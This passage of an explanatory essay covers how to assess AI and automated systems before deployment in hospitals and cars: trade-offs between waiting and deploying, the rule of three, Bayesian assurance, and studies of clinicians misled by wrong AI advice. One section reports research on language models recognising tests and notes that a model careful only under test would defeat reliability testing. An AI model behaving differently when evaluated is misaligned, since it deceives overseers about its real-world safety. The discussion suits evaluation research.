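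Updates are another difficulty. An approved drug will have the same ingredients next year, but a supplier can replace the model inside an alarm overnight. The new version may be better on average but worse for some patients the old version worked well for. Unless someone checks the new version, the hospital is relying on evidence about the old one.

The third difference is that one flaw can be present everywhere at once. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, observe that putting the same computer driver in every car lets a whole fleet learn from one car's experience, but also exposes it to a single fault. A defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the manufacturer withdrew it, and a power cut that disabled traffic lights could disrupt hundreds of cars in the same hour. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes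 separately, and a forecast that assumes the same of automated cars may look reassuring but fail to account for these simultaneous failures.

Some specialists want the law to reflect these difficulties. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has over 3,000 members, including psychologists and engineers who study how people work with machines. In March 2026 it objected to what it saw as a US government push to use immature AI in defence. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) urges Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, such as defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport, unless the AI meets two sets of conditions.

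One set of requirements concerns safeguards. People overseeing the AI must be able to see what it is doing, how well it is performing and whether it can handle what comes next. The AI must remain accountable to human decision makers, keep within safety constraints and be protected against cyber-attacks and manipulation. The other set concerns testing. Someone must have validated that the AI performs accurately in the context of use, that unexpected behaviour can be detected and corrected, and that the people working with the AI can understand its decisions and respond to its errors.

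The statement is a professional society's position and contains no new experiment, and the society's members would be among those doing the testing it calls for. Its claims about what AI cannot yet do may soon be out of date, but its conditions would be just as sensible for a far more capable system. The conditions rightly cover the people as well as the machine, but they don't specify how accurate a system must be or compare it with how well people do today. They also wouldn't apply to an alarm based on a points table, although it could miss the same patients. The society's reasoning is broader than its proposal, since it starts from the principle that every major technology in weapons systems needs rigorous testing before operational use, and the society asks only that AI be no exception.

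### The cost of waiting

While a life-saving technology is being tested, people die whom it could have saved. Their deaths matter as much as those a faulty technology causes, but regulators may give them too little weight because the victims are harder to identify. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research institute RAND, tried to estimate how many such deaths there could be if the United States waited for nearly perfect automated cars.

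RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of Kalra and Groves's scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which reach buyers in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500, and in the near term in most.

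All 500 scenarios come from one model, so the result is less sturdy than their number makes it look. In that model cars improve largely by driving, so a delay leads to more deaths both while people wait and later, because the cars learn more slowly. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report. Still, the basic point does not depend on the exact figures. If a car is safer than the drivers it would replace, keeping it off the road until it is nearly perfect will probably lead to more deaths.

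It is hard to know whether a car really is safer. Both scenarios begin with cars that are already better than the average driver, but RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling whether a particular model had reached such a threshold. A car that its makers believe is 10% safer may turn out to be 10% more dangerous. Kalra and Groves make a strong case against demanding perfection, but they assume the car is safer, which is what assessment before deployment is supposed to establish. Kalra thought the right time to deploy was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", partly because a public backlash after one crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay.

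Some supporters of early deployment might even accept cars that are worse than human drivers at first, in return for faster improvement. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could accept that transfer, but it would be hard to justify to the pedestrians who would die in the early years and who never agreed to it.

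### Deploy or test: an example

A simple calculation can show when delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients die each year in a group of hospitals because nobody notices in time that they are deteriorating. A good alarm would cut this to 80. A bad one would raise it to 160, because nurses would come to rely on it and make fewer rounds. The hospitals don't know which kind they are buying, but they could find out by testing it for a year without exposing any patients to it.

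If the chance that the alarm is good is 0.7, installing it at once leads to an expected 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 160 = 104 deaths a year. If the hospitals test it first, nothing changes in the first year, so the expected number is 100, which is 4 fewer than if they had installed it at once. After that they install the alarm only if it is good, so the expected number falls to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86 a year.

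If the chance that the alarm reduces deaths is 0.9, installing it at once leads to an expected 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 160 = 88 deaths a year. Testing it first leads to 100 deaths in the first year and an expected 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100 = 82 a year after that. Testing therefore results in 12 more deaths in the first year and 6 fewer in each later year. Both policies total 264 deaths after three years, and testing has the lower total from the fourth year on.

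That comparison assumes that the hospitals would keep using a bad alarm indefinitely. If they noticed the problem and withdrew the alarm after a year, they would get the benefit of the test without having waited for it:

| Expected deaths | Chance of a good alarm: 0.7 | Chance of a good alarm: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once, never withdraw | 104 every year | 88 every year |
| Install at once, withdraw a bad alarm after one year | 104, then 86 a year | 88, then 82 a year |
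| Test for one year, install only if good | 100, then 86 a year | 100, then 82 a year |

If the chance is 0.7, testing is better either way. If it is 0.9, the answer depends on how soon someone would notice a bad alarm and withdraw it. If they did so within a year, testing would never make up for the 12 lives lost to delay, but if they took more than three years, it would save more lives than the delay lost.

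The hospitals might well not notice the extra deaths quickly. Sixty more deaths a year across 100 hospitals would raise the average from one per hospital to 1.6, and no single hospital would see anything unusual. Staff might put each death down to the patient's illness. By the time anyone added up the figures, the hospitals might also have cut their night staff and be unable to manage without the alarm. Anyone who argues for immediate deployment because a bad system would soon be discovered should therefore be able to show who is counting the deaths and who has the power to withdraw the system.

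A hospital also needs evidence for its estimate of the chance that the alarm is good. In this example, immediate installation gives fewer expected deaths in the first year than the test only if that chance is above 0.75. A hospital that has seen only a sales presentation has no basis for choosing 0.9 over 0.7, and the evidence that would justify the higher figure is itself a form of prior assessment. The case for immediate installation would be stronger, though, if the test took longer or could give the wrong answer. If the test took two years, the hospitals with a chance of 0.9 would lose 24 lives to the delay and need four more years to make up the loss.

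### Compared with whom?

The example compares the alarm with the 100 deaths that already occur, and some people argue that this is the only fair comparison. They reason that nurses miss deteriorating patients and drivers fall asleep, so a machine should only have to do better than unaided people. This correctly answers anyone who demands perfection. Koopman and Widen agree that being at least as safe as a human driver is necessary, but they show that the human baseline is hard to establish and argue that meeting it is not sufficient.

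A new automated car on empty city streets in good weather will look safe compared with human drivers overall, whose cars average 12 years old and who sometimes drive in snow, at dusk or drunk. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile vary about fivefold with the type of road alone. A manufacturer could therefore beat the human average even if its computer drove no better than a sober person would in the same car on the same road.

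The average can also hide harm caused by the automation itself. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall of a driving-automation feature whose early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the US fleet, because they had other safety equipment that most cars lacked. The feature therefore looked like a success when compared with the average driver, even though the same cars were safer with it off.

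The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research on people, has a better rule, which is to test a new treatment against the best proven one. For the ward alarm, the fair comparison is with whatever else the hospital could realistically do for its patients, such as using a points table or hiring another night nurse for the same money. Sometimes there is no realistic alternative. A person in a mental health crisis who is cut off by snow may have only a chatbot to turn to, and then even a mediocre one might help. That would justify offering it to people in her position, but not replacing a crisis line that works.

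Total deaths may also fall while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's remark that a car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, despite the 900 lives saved overall. Pedestrians would bear the harm of a change that benefited occupants. An assessment should therefore report who is harmed as well as how many.

### Starting small

Hospitals can introduce the alarm in stages instead of deploying it everywhere at once or testing it indefinitely. If a tenth of the hospitals in the example installed it for the first year, a bad alarm would cause 6 extra deaths instead of 60, and a good one would already save 2 lives. Introducing it gradually also catches problems that no earlier test could have found. Weidinger and colleagues describe, for example, how reports to a US database linked a COVID-19 vaccine to inflammation of the heart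 muscle, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

The most detailed plan of this kind for AI is in psychiatry. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) worry that chatbot replies that suit a typical reader may harm a patient whose illness leads them to interpret the words differently. For example, if a patient with untreated paranoia writes that a drug cartel is after him, a chatbot that takes this as fact may advise him to go into hiding. They propose starting with low-risk uses under close clinical supervision, such as support for people with mild depression, and logging the conversations to find where replies start to conflict with treatment. Clinicians would then extend the chatbot to neighbouring groups one at a time, with fresh evidence for each. General use would follow only for the combinations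 of patient and setting that had passed. A substantial update to the model would require a new evaluation, and bad results would lead to withdrawal.

Garcia and colleagues anticipate the objection that such caution delays care. They answer that a rushed launch could permanently destroy patients' trust, and that the group at risk may be large, since about 23% of Americans had some form of mental illness in 2022. This answer is incomplete because it leaves out how many people would suffer without any help during the delay. They note that some rural areas of the country have one psychiatrist for more than 30,000 people. Their plan is also only a proposal, with no reported results.

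A small first stage can still be unsafe or uninformative. While its application for thalidomide was pending, the American company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what it called clinical trials. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. No law required the doctors to keep records of the drug or follow up their patients, so the company exposed thousands of people with no reliable way to learn from what happened to them.

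Before any patient depends on the alarm, the hospital should have finished the kind of trial runs that Wood expects of handlers, with the ratings hidden from the staff treating patients. Since hidden ratings can't show how nurses will respond, it should also have watched nurses use the alarm in simulated night shifts. By then it needs a good idea of the worst the alarm could plausibly do, and grounds for thinking that ordinary rounds would catch it. It must also know how many patients deteriorate unnoticed now, or it will have nothing to compare the results with. Someone must have the authority to stop using the alarm, and the grounds for stopping must be written down before anyone has an interest in continuing. The hospital also has to keep enough skilled staff to go back to the old way of working.

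A careful first stage would limit the damage from a bad alarm, but it might not show whether the alarm is good or bad. In a tenth of the hospitals in the example, the expected number of deaths in a year is 10 without the alarm, 8 with a good one and 16 with a bad one. If deaths are independent, then even without the alarm a year with 8 would be unremarkable, and a year with 16 or more would occur by chance about once in twenty years.

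## What testing can prove about rare fatal errors

If the alarm missed no one for a year, that would be a better result than any of those totals, but how much it proved would depend on how many patients had deteriorated that year.

### The rule of three

Suppose the alarm has the same chance, p, of missing each emergency, and the emergencies are independent of one another. It catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long unbroken run is unlikely if p is large, so statisticians look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible:

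1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If an alarm has caught all 300 emergencies, the upper bound on its miss rate is therefore about 1 in 100. If it had missed one, the hospital would need about 470 emergencies in total to support the same bound.

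The bound means that if the alarm missed 1 in 100 or more, a run of 300 catches would have had at most a 5% chance. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 100, because that chance also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on either one.

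Testing works well for a target failure rate of 1 in 100, because a group of hospitals could collect the 300 emergencies needed fairly quickly. Even a target of 1 in 1,000 needs only 3,000. Testing becomes harder when a failure would be so harmful that it must be far rarer than that.

### A billion flight hours and 275 million miles

Regulators require that a failure that would prevent a commercial aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not be expected in the operational life of all aircraft of its type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a rate of no more than about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that bound takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years of testing with a thousand aircraft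 flying day and night.

The target is less extreme than it sounds, partly because an aircraft has many systems that must meet it. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that even a single system that met it would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated car would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than the average driver. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

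That assumes nobody dies. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, allowing for the deaths they would still cause, requires about 5 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars more than two centuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can use road records to settle questions about those sooner.

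### Why there is no shortcut through testing

Engineers understood most of these limits on testing by 1993, when Butler and Finelli examined proposed ways around them in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The simplest is to test many copies at once. They calculated that if a system failed on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, as required, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

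As programmers fix bugs, the failure rate falls, so they might also hope to project that trend forward to the rate they need. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program that had failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough for an aircraft after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

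Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging improves a program more and more slowly. The bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing each one improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A manufacturer's good record can't prove that its next product will be safe enough either. If a company's last n products all met their safety target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, so the new product has about an 8% chance of falling short. They concluded that engineers might succeed in building a system as dependable as an aircraft needs, but would not know it until the system had been in use for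 a very long time.

Testing can be sped up for systems that handle inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight computer handling ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but a system handling one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Alarm software that rates a patient every few minutes is also fairly slow, so a hospital could run it on years of old records in a short time, though someone would still have to establish which of those patients had been deteriorating. The nurse's work can't be sped up, so faster testing is possible for the software alone but not for the nurse and software together.

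### What earlier evidence can add

The calculations so far treat the system as if people knew nothing about it except its test results. Littlewood and Strigini show how little can be concluded from that position. Someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000. (Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to say that an aircraft system needs a billion hours of testing. The rule of three gives 3 billion because it asks for a 95% bound and not even odds.)

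People usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have inspected the design, proved that parts of it are correct or used similar systems for years. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results by starting from a *prior*, a statement of how probable each possible failure rate was before the test. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and a prior chosen for convenience may contain optimism that no evidence supports. When the test data contain few or no failures, that optimism can determine the conclusion.

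*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The most pessimistic assumption assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is unsafe but takes the most driving to detect. The odds that the car is good are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a good car is slightly more likely to complete it. Roughly doubling the odds takes ln(19/9) divided by the difference between the two cars' death rates per mile, or about 69 million miles, which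 is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9. Raising those odds the required 171-fold takes 476 million miles. The whole saving therefore comes from evidence gathered before the car reached the road, and anyone who claims the saving should be able to produce that evidence.

The method has two other limits. No amount of driving will support a claim stronger than the engineers' original goal, because the prior doesn't distinguish a car that just meets the goal from a better one. The method also loses its advantage once people die. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, with 43 deaths on record, the conservative method required 79 billion miles and the conventional one 5 billion. A car as good as the engineers hoped might almost never kill anyone, so on the most cautious reading each death is strong evidence that the car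 falls short of their goal.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how prior evidence could make assurance feasible for conventional software. If assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. This means they don't need a billion hours at the start. If the few aircraft in service will fly 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin, and that year's record supports the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept Koopman's objection that early passengers bear more risk than later ones, and answer that the early risk must itself be low enough to tolerate, an answer that works only if the 95% confidence is justified.

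Prior confidence is much harder to justify with AI. Engineers become confident in conventional software by understanding how it works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for opaque machine-learning models. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler, well-understood mechanisms that catch its errors. Zhao and colleagues similarly expect much of the prior confidence in automated cars to come from safety subsystems that stop the car, perhaps without using machine learning. On the ward, such a mechanism could be a fixed rule that sounds the alarm whenever a patient's oxygen falls below a set level, whatever the model's rating. Engineers can verify that rule completely, but it will miss a patient who is bleeding while their oxygen is normal. In a car, even the safety subsystem may need AI to recognise a pedestrian.

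### When the trials don't match the real work

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Any of these can be false without any sign of it in the test results.

Suppose the 300 emergencies came from one winter, and most of the patients had pneumonia after similar operations. If they amounted to 30 different situations, each repeated ten times, the upper bound would be closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 100. Readings from a single patient are even less independent, because an alarm that misjudges her once will probably misjudge her again an hour later. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

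The tests must also be a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new environment can require. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the 95% claim there, and its makers want to move it to a second city. If they are 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need another 19 million miles there. If they are only 80% confident, they need about 170 million, more than they needed in the first city, because no amount of driving in the first city can remove the doubt about whether the second is different.

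Failure records that omit detail can also make a system look safer than full records would. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) compare an assessor who knows only that a safety monitor failed with one who knows whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Until a failure occurs, both need the same amount of testing. After one failure, the first assessor can regain confidence if the monitor then runs long enough without another. The second, starting from the same beliefs, may never regain it, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. A hospital log has this defect if it records both missed dangers and false alarms as "alarm error".

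Test results may no longer apply once a system changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version of a car's software needs some road testing. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair could do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that most safety standards already require manufacturers to retest and recertify a system when they change it, and expects AI to need additional rules because developers update models repeatedly. If a supplier replaced the alarm's model every month, a hospital relying on the rule of three would need 300 new emergencies each month to keep its bound of 1 in 100.

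No real test satisfies all these assumptions, but the calculation is still useful. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, argues for checking what the evidence would support if nothing ever changed and all the evidence were relevant. If the evidence wouldn't support a claim even under those ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Systems that recognise a test

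Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A points table cannot behave differently, but conventional software can. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their exhaust fumes until it was over. A large language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since tests have features such as tidy scenarios and invented names.

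In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and the AI company OpenAI reported that during an experimental training run, the share of cases in which a model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This result comes from a single run, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers could count only the cases in which recognition was visible.

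If a model is careful when a situation looks like a test and careless otherwise, the rule of three can't bound its error rate in real use, even after a million passes, because none of the trials sampled the careless behaviour. The best remedy is to make the trials the same as real work. Trial runs with the ratings hidden from staff do this for the alarm, because the software receives exactly the inputs it would receive in use. This is harder for an AI that acts, such as one that adjusts a drug pump, because its actions would have to reach the patient for the trial to match real work.

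### Average ability and dependability

Developers usually report how capable an AI is on average, but an AI with a high average can still be undependable. Suppose two alarms each catch 85% of emergencies at any single reading, and both take three readings before a patient is beyond help. If the first alarm's misses are random at each reading, it misses an emergency all three times in 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3%, of cases. If the second always misses the same kinds of patient, it misses all three times in 15% of cases.

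In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) try to measure such differences in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They assess whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm those failures do. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested general-purpose agents on standard benchmarks, so the findings are a reason to measure a medical system's reliability separately, but they don't estimate it.

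METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In METR's 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were roughly a fifth as long. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for work in which a failure can kill.

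If an AI had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, the tasks it completed 99.9% of the time would be about 1/700 as long as those it completed half the time. An AI that finished twelve-hour tasks half the time would then reach 99.9% only on tasks of about a minute. This is only an illustration, because the chance of error is probably not constant, and METR found a wider gap between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success than this model predicts. But it shows why a hospital can't judge from impressive results on long tasks whether it can depend on the AI for short ones.

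### When the nurse and the alarm miss the same patient

Since no test can show that one component almost never fails, engineers often combine several. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no piece of software has to be extremely dependable. They cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants, under which assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 successful tests could support that figure. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would together fail once in a million. Testing each safeguard successfully 3,000 times could support that claim, while testing them as a pair would take 3 million successful tests.

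How much reliability is gained by combining several versions of a program depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three versions, written by separate teams, that run once a second and decide by majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

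A nurse and an alarm are also two safeguards that work in different ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either can summon a doctor, the alarm misses 15% of emergencies, and the nurse working alone misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1.5% of emergencies (0.15 × 0.10).

Suppose that some patients, such as those on beta-blockers, are difficult for both the nurse and the alarm. If the nurse misses 40% of the patients the alarm misses, then 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%, of emergencies go unnoticed. That is four times the manufacturer's figure but still better than the nurse alone. As long as she works exactly as she did before, the pair cannot miss more emergencies than she did alone, because any patient they both miss is one she would have missed anyway.

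The pair can do worse than she did alone only if the alarm changes how she works. Suppose she comes to rely on it, so that she misses 80% of the emergencies it rates as safe and 1% of those it flags. She then misses 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.01, or 12.85%, of all emergencies, which is more than she missed before the hospital added the alarm.

| Out of 1,000 emergencies | Missed when the alarm is silent (150) | Missed when it sounds (850) | Total missed |
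|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone, no alarm | – | – | 100 |
| Independent misses, either can call a doctor | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Some patients difficult for both | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Nurse relies on the alarm | 120 | 8.5 | 128.5 |

With these numbers, the nurse does worse with the alarm than without it once she misses more than 61% of the emergencies it misses. With a better alarm, she could rely on it more before doing worse than she does alone. If the alarm missed 5% of emergencies and she still missed 80% of those, she would miss just under 5% of all emergencies, about half of what she misses alone. So reliance isn't always harmful, and a hospital can't judge it without knowing how often the alarm is wrong. The 80% is invented, although experiments on overreliance have found errors in the same direction.

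To find out which row of the table describes the ward, the hospital has to measure how often nurses who use the alarm notice the patients it misses, because the alarm's 15% and the nurse's 10% aren't enough to determine this. The measurement becomes harder as the alarm improves. A thousand emergencies provide 150 missed patients at a miss rate of 15%, enough for a reasonable estimate, but only ten at 1%. Researchers can create more cases by making the alarm fail on purpose in simulated shifts, but the nurses know it's a test and may be more watchful than on an ordinary night.

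## Experiments in which people receive wrong advice from AI

To give people wrong advice, researchers choose cases that the software gets wrong, or write the advice themselves and present it as the software's. They then compare people's answers with those given without advice or with correct advice. Nobody gets hurt, because the cases come from old patient records or are invented.

### Nurses with a misleading warning tool

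The experiment closest to the ward alarm appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten past intensive care cases under four conditions: with no AI, with the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with a chart of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant readings, and with both the percentage and the marks.

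Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and everyone else low. The researchers measured how far the AI moved these ratings in the right or wrong direction, as a percentage of the gap between the average ratings that nurses gave the two groups without AI. As a made-up example, suppose nurses without AI gave emergencies an average of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would raise an emergency's rating by 1.8 points, from 7 to 8.8. A 100% deterioration would lower it by 3 points, from 7 to 4, which is the average for non-emergency patients.

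When the AI's predictions were most correct, nurses performed 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96 to 120% worse and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. These percentages are based on nurses' levels of concern, not on deaths, and a nurse who rates her concern too low may still check on the patient.

Nurses working alone found some cases easy that the algorithm had struggled with. But when they saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. A hospital therefore can't assume that nurses and an algorithm will cover each other's weaknesses just because they struggle with different cases. Further analysis suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how nurses thought about the patients. They don't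 blame laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI.

Most of the participants were students, and twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether years on a ward would have protected them.

### Testing the nurse and the tool together

Morey and colleagues call their method *joint activity testing*. The testers choose how to make the work steadily harder and how to score the joint performance of people and machine. They then give people a range of cases, including ones where the tool does well, badly and somewhere in between. They plot the joint score against difficulty, in what Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls a joint performance graph. The graph should show whether performance declines gradually as the work gets harder or collapses at some point, a weakness that engineers call brittleness.

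Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to predict what will happen in untested situations by extending the trend from tested ones. This is their most ambitious claim and the hardest to check. An alarm that performs only slightly worse as patients' conditions become more complicated might still fail completely for patients on beta-blockers, because the drug creates a different kind of difficulty.

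They propose three rules for testing a tool before deployment:

1. Test the AI together with the people who will use it.
2. Include cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, and consider each kind separately.
3. Don't rely on patching the faults that testing reveals. Help people to recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected.

The second rule is needed because an average can hide the cases in which a tool makes nurses perform worse. Suppose a tool is at its best in 19 cases out of 20 and at its most misleading in the other. With the midpoints of the ranges above, 60% better and 108% worse, nurses would perform about 52% better on average. A hospital that saw only this average would buy the tool, unaware that nurses would do far worse with it than without it for one patient in 20. Buying the tool might still be right, but the hospital would want to know which patients those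 were.

The third rule is needed because tests miss some faults and patches can add new ones. A hospital that discovers the problem with beta-blockers should have it fixed, but should also let nurses practise on cases where the alarm is wrong for some other reason.

The inventors of joint activity testing admit that it is slow, expensive and hard to do well. They also describe testing people and AI together as the only reliable way at present to predict the effects of using them together, though they are developing software to support the method. The method measures only how much harm a mistake does, not how often the tool will make one on a real ward.

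### Doctors with wrong suggestions

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists, ranging from beginners to experts, to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that the researchers had only simulated the product. For each mammogram, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to make the system credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

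*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on brain scans. Each reader saw 20 cases with and without AI, and in some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans with a false AI finding rated as normal: without AI → with AI |
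|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped readers in both experiments but fully protected them only in the second, and each of those figures comes from just 30 ratings. The two experiments also tested different mistakes. An expert can look at the spot the AI has marked and see a normal artery, but a wrong category for a whole mammogram gives the expert nothing specific to check.

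The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap reflects help from the right ones, and the figures can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Other experiments can show how people perform without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI advice.

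Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found the same in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians. They gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

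Some studies overcount overreliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake unaided. A comparison group without AI advice helps estimate how often that happens.

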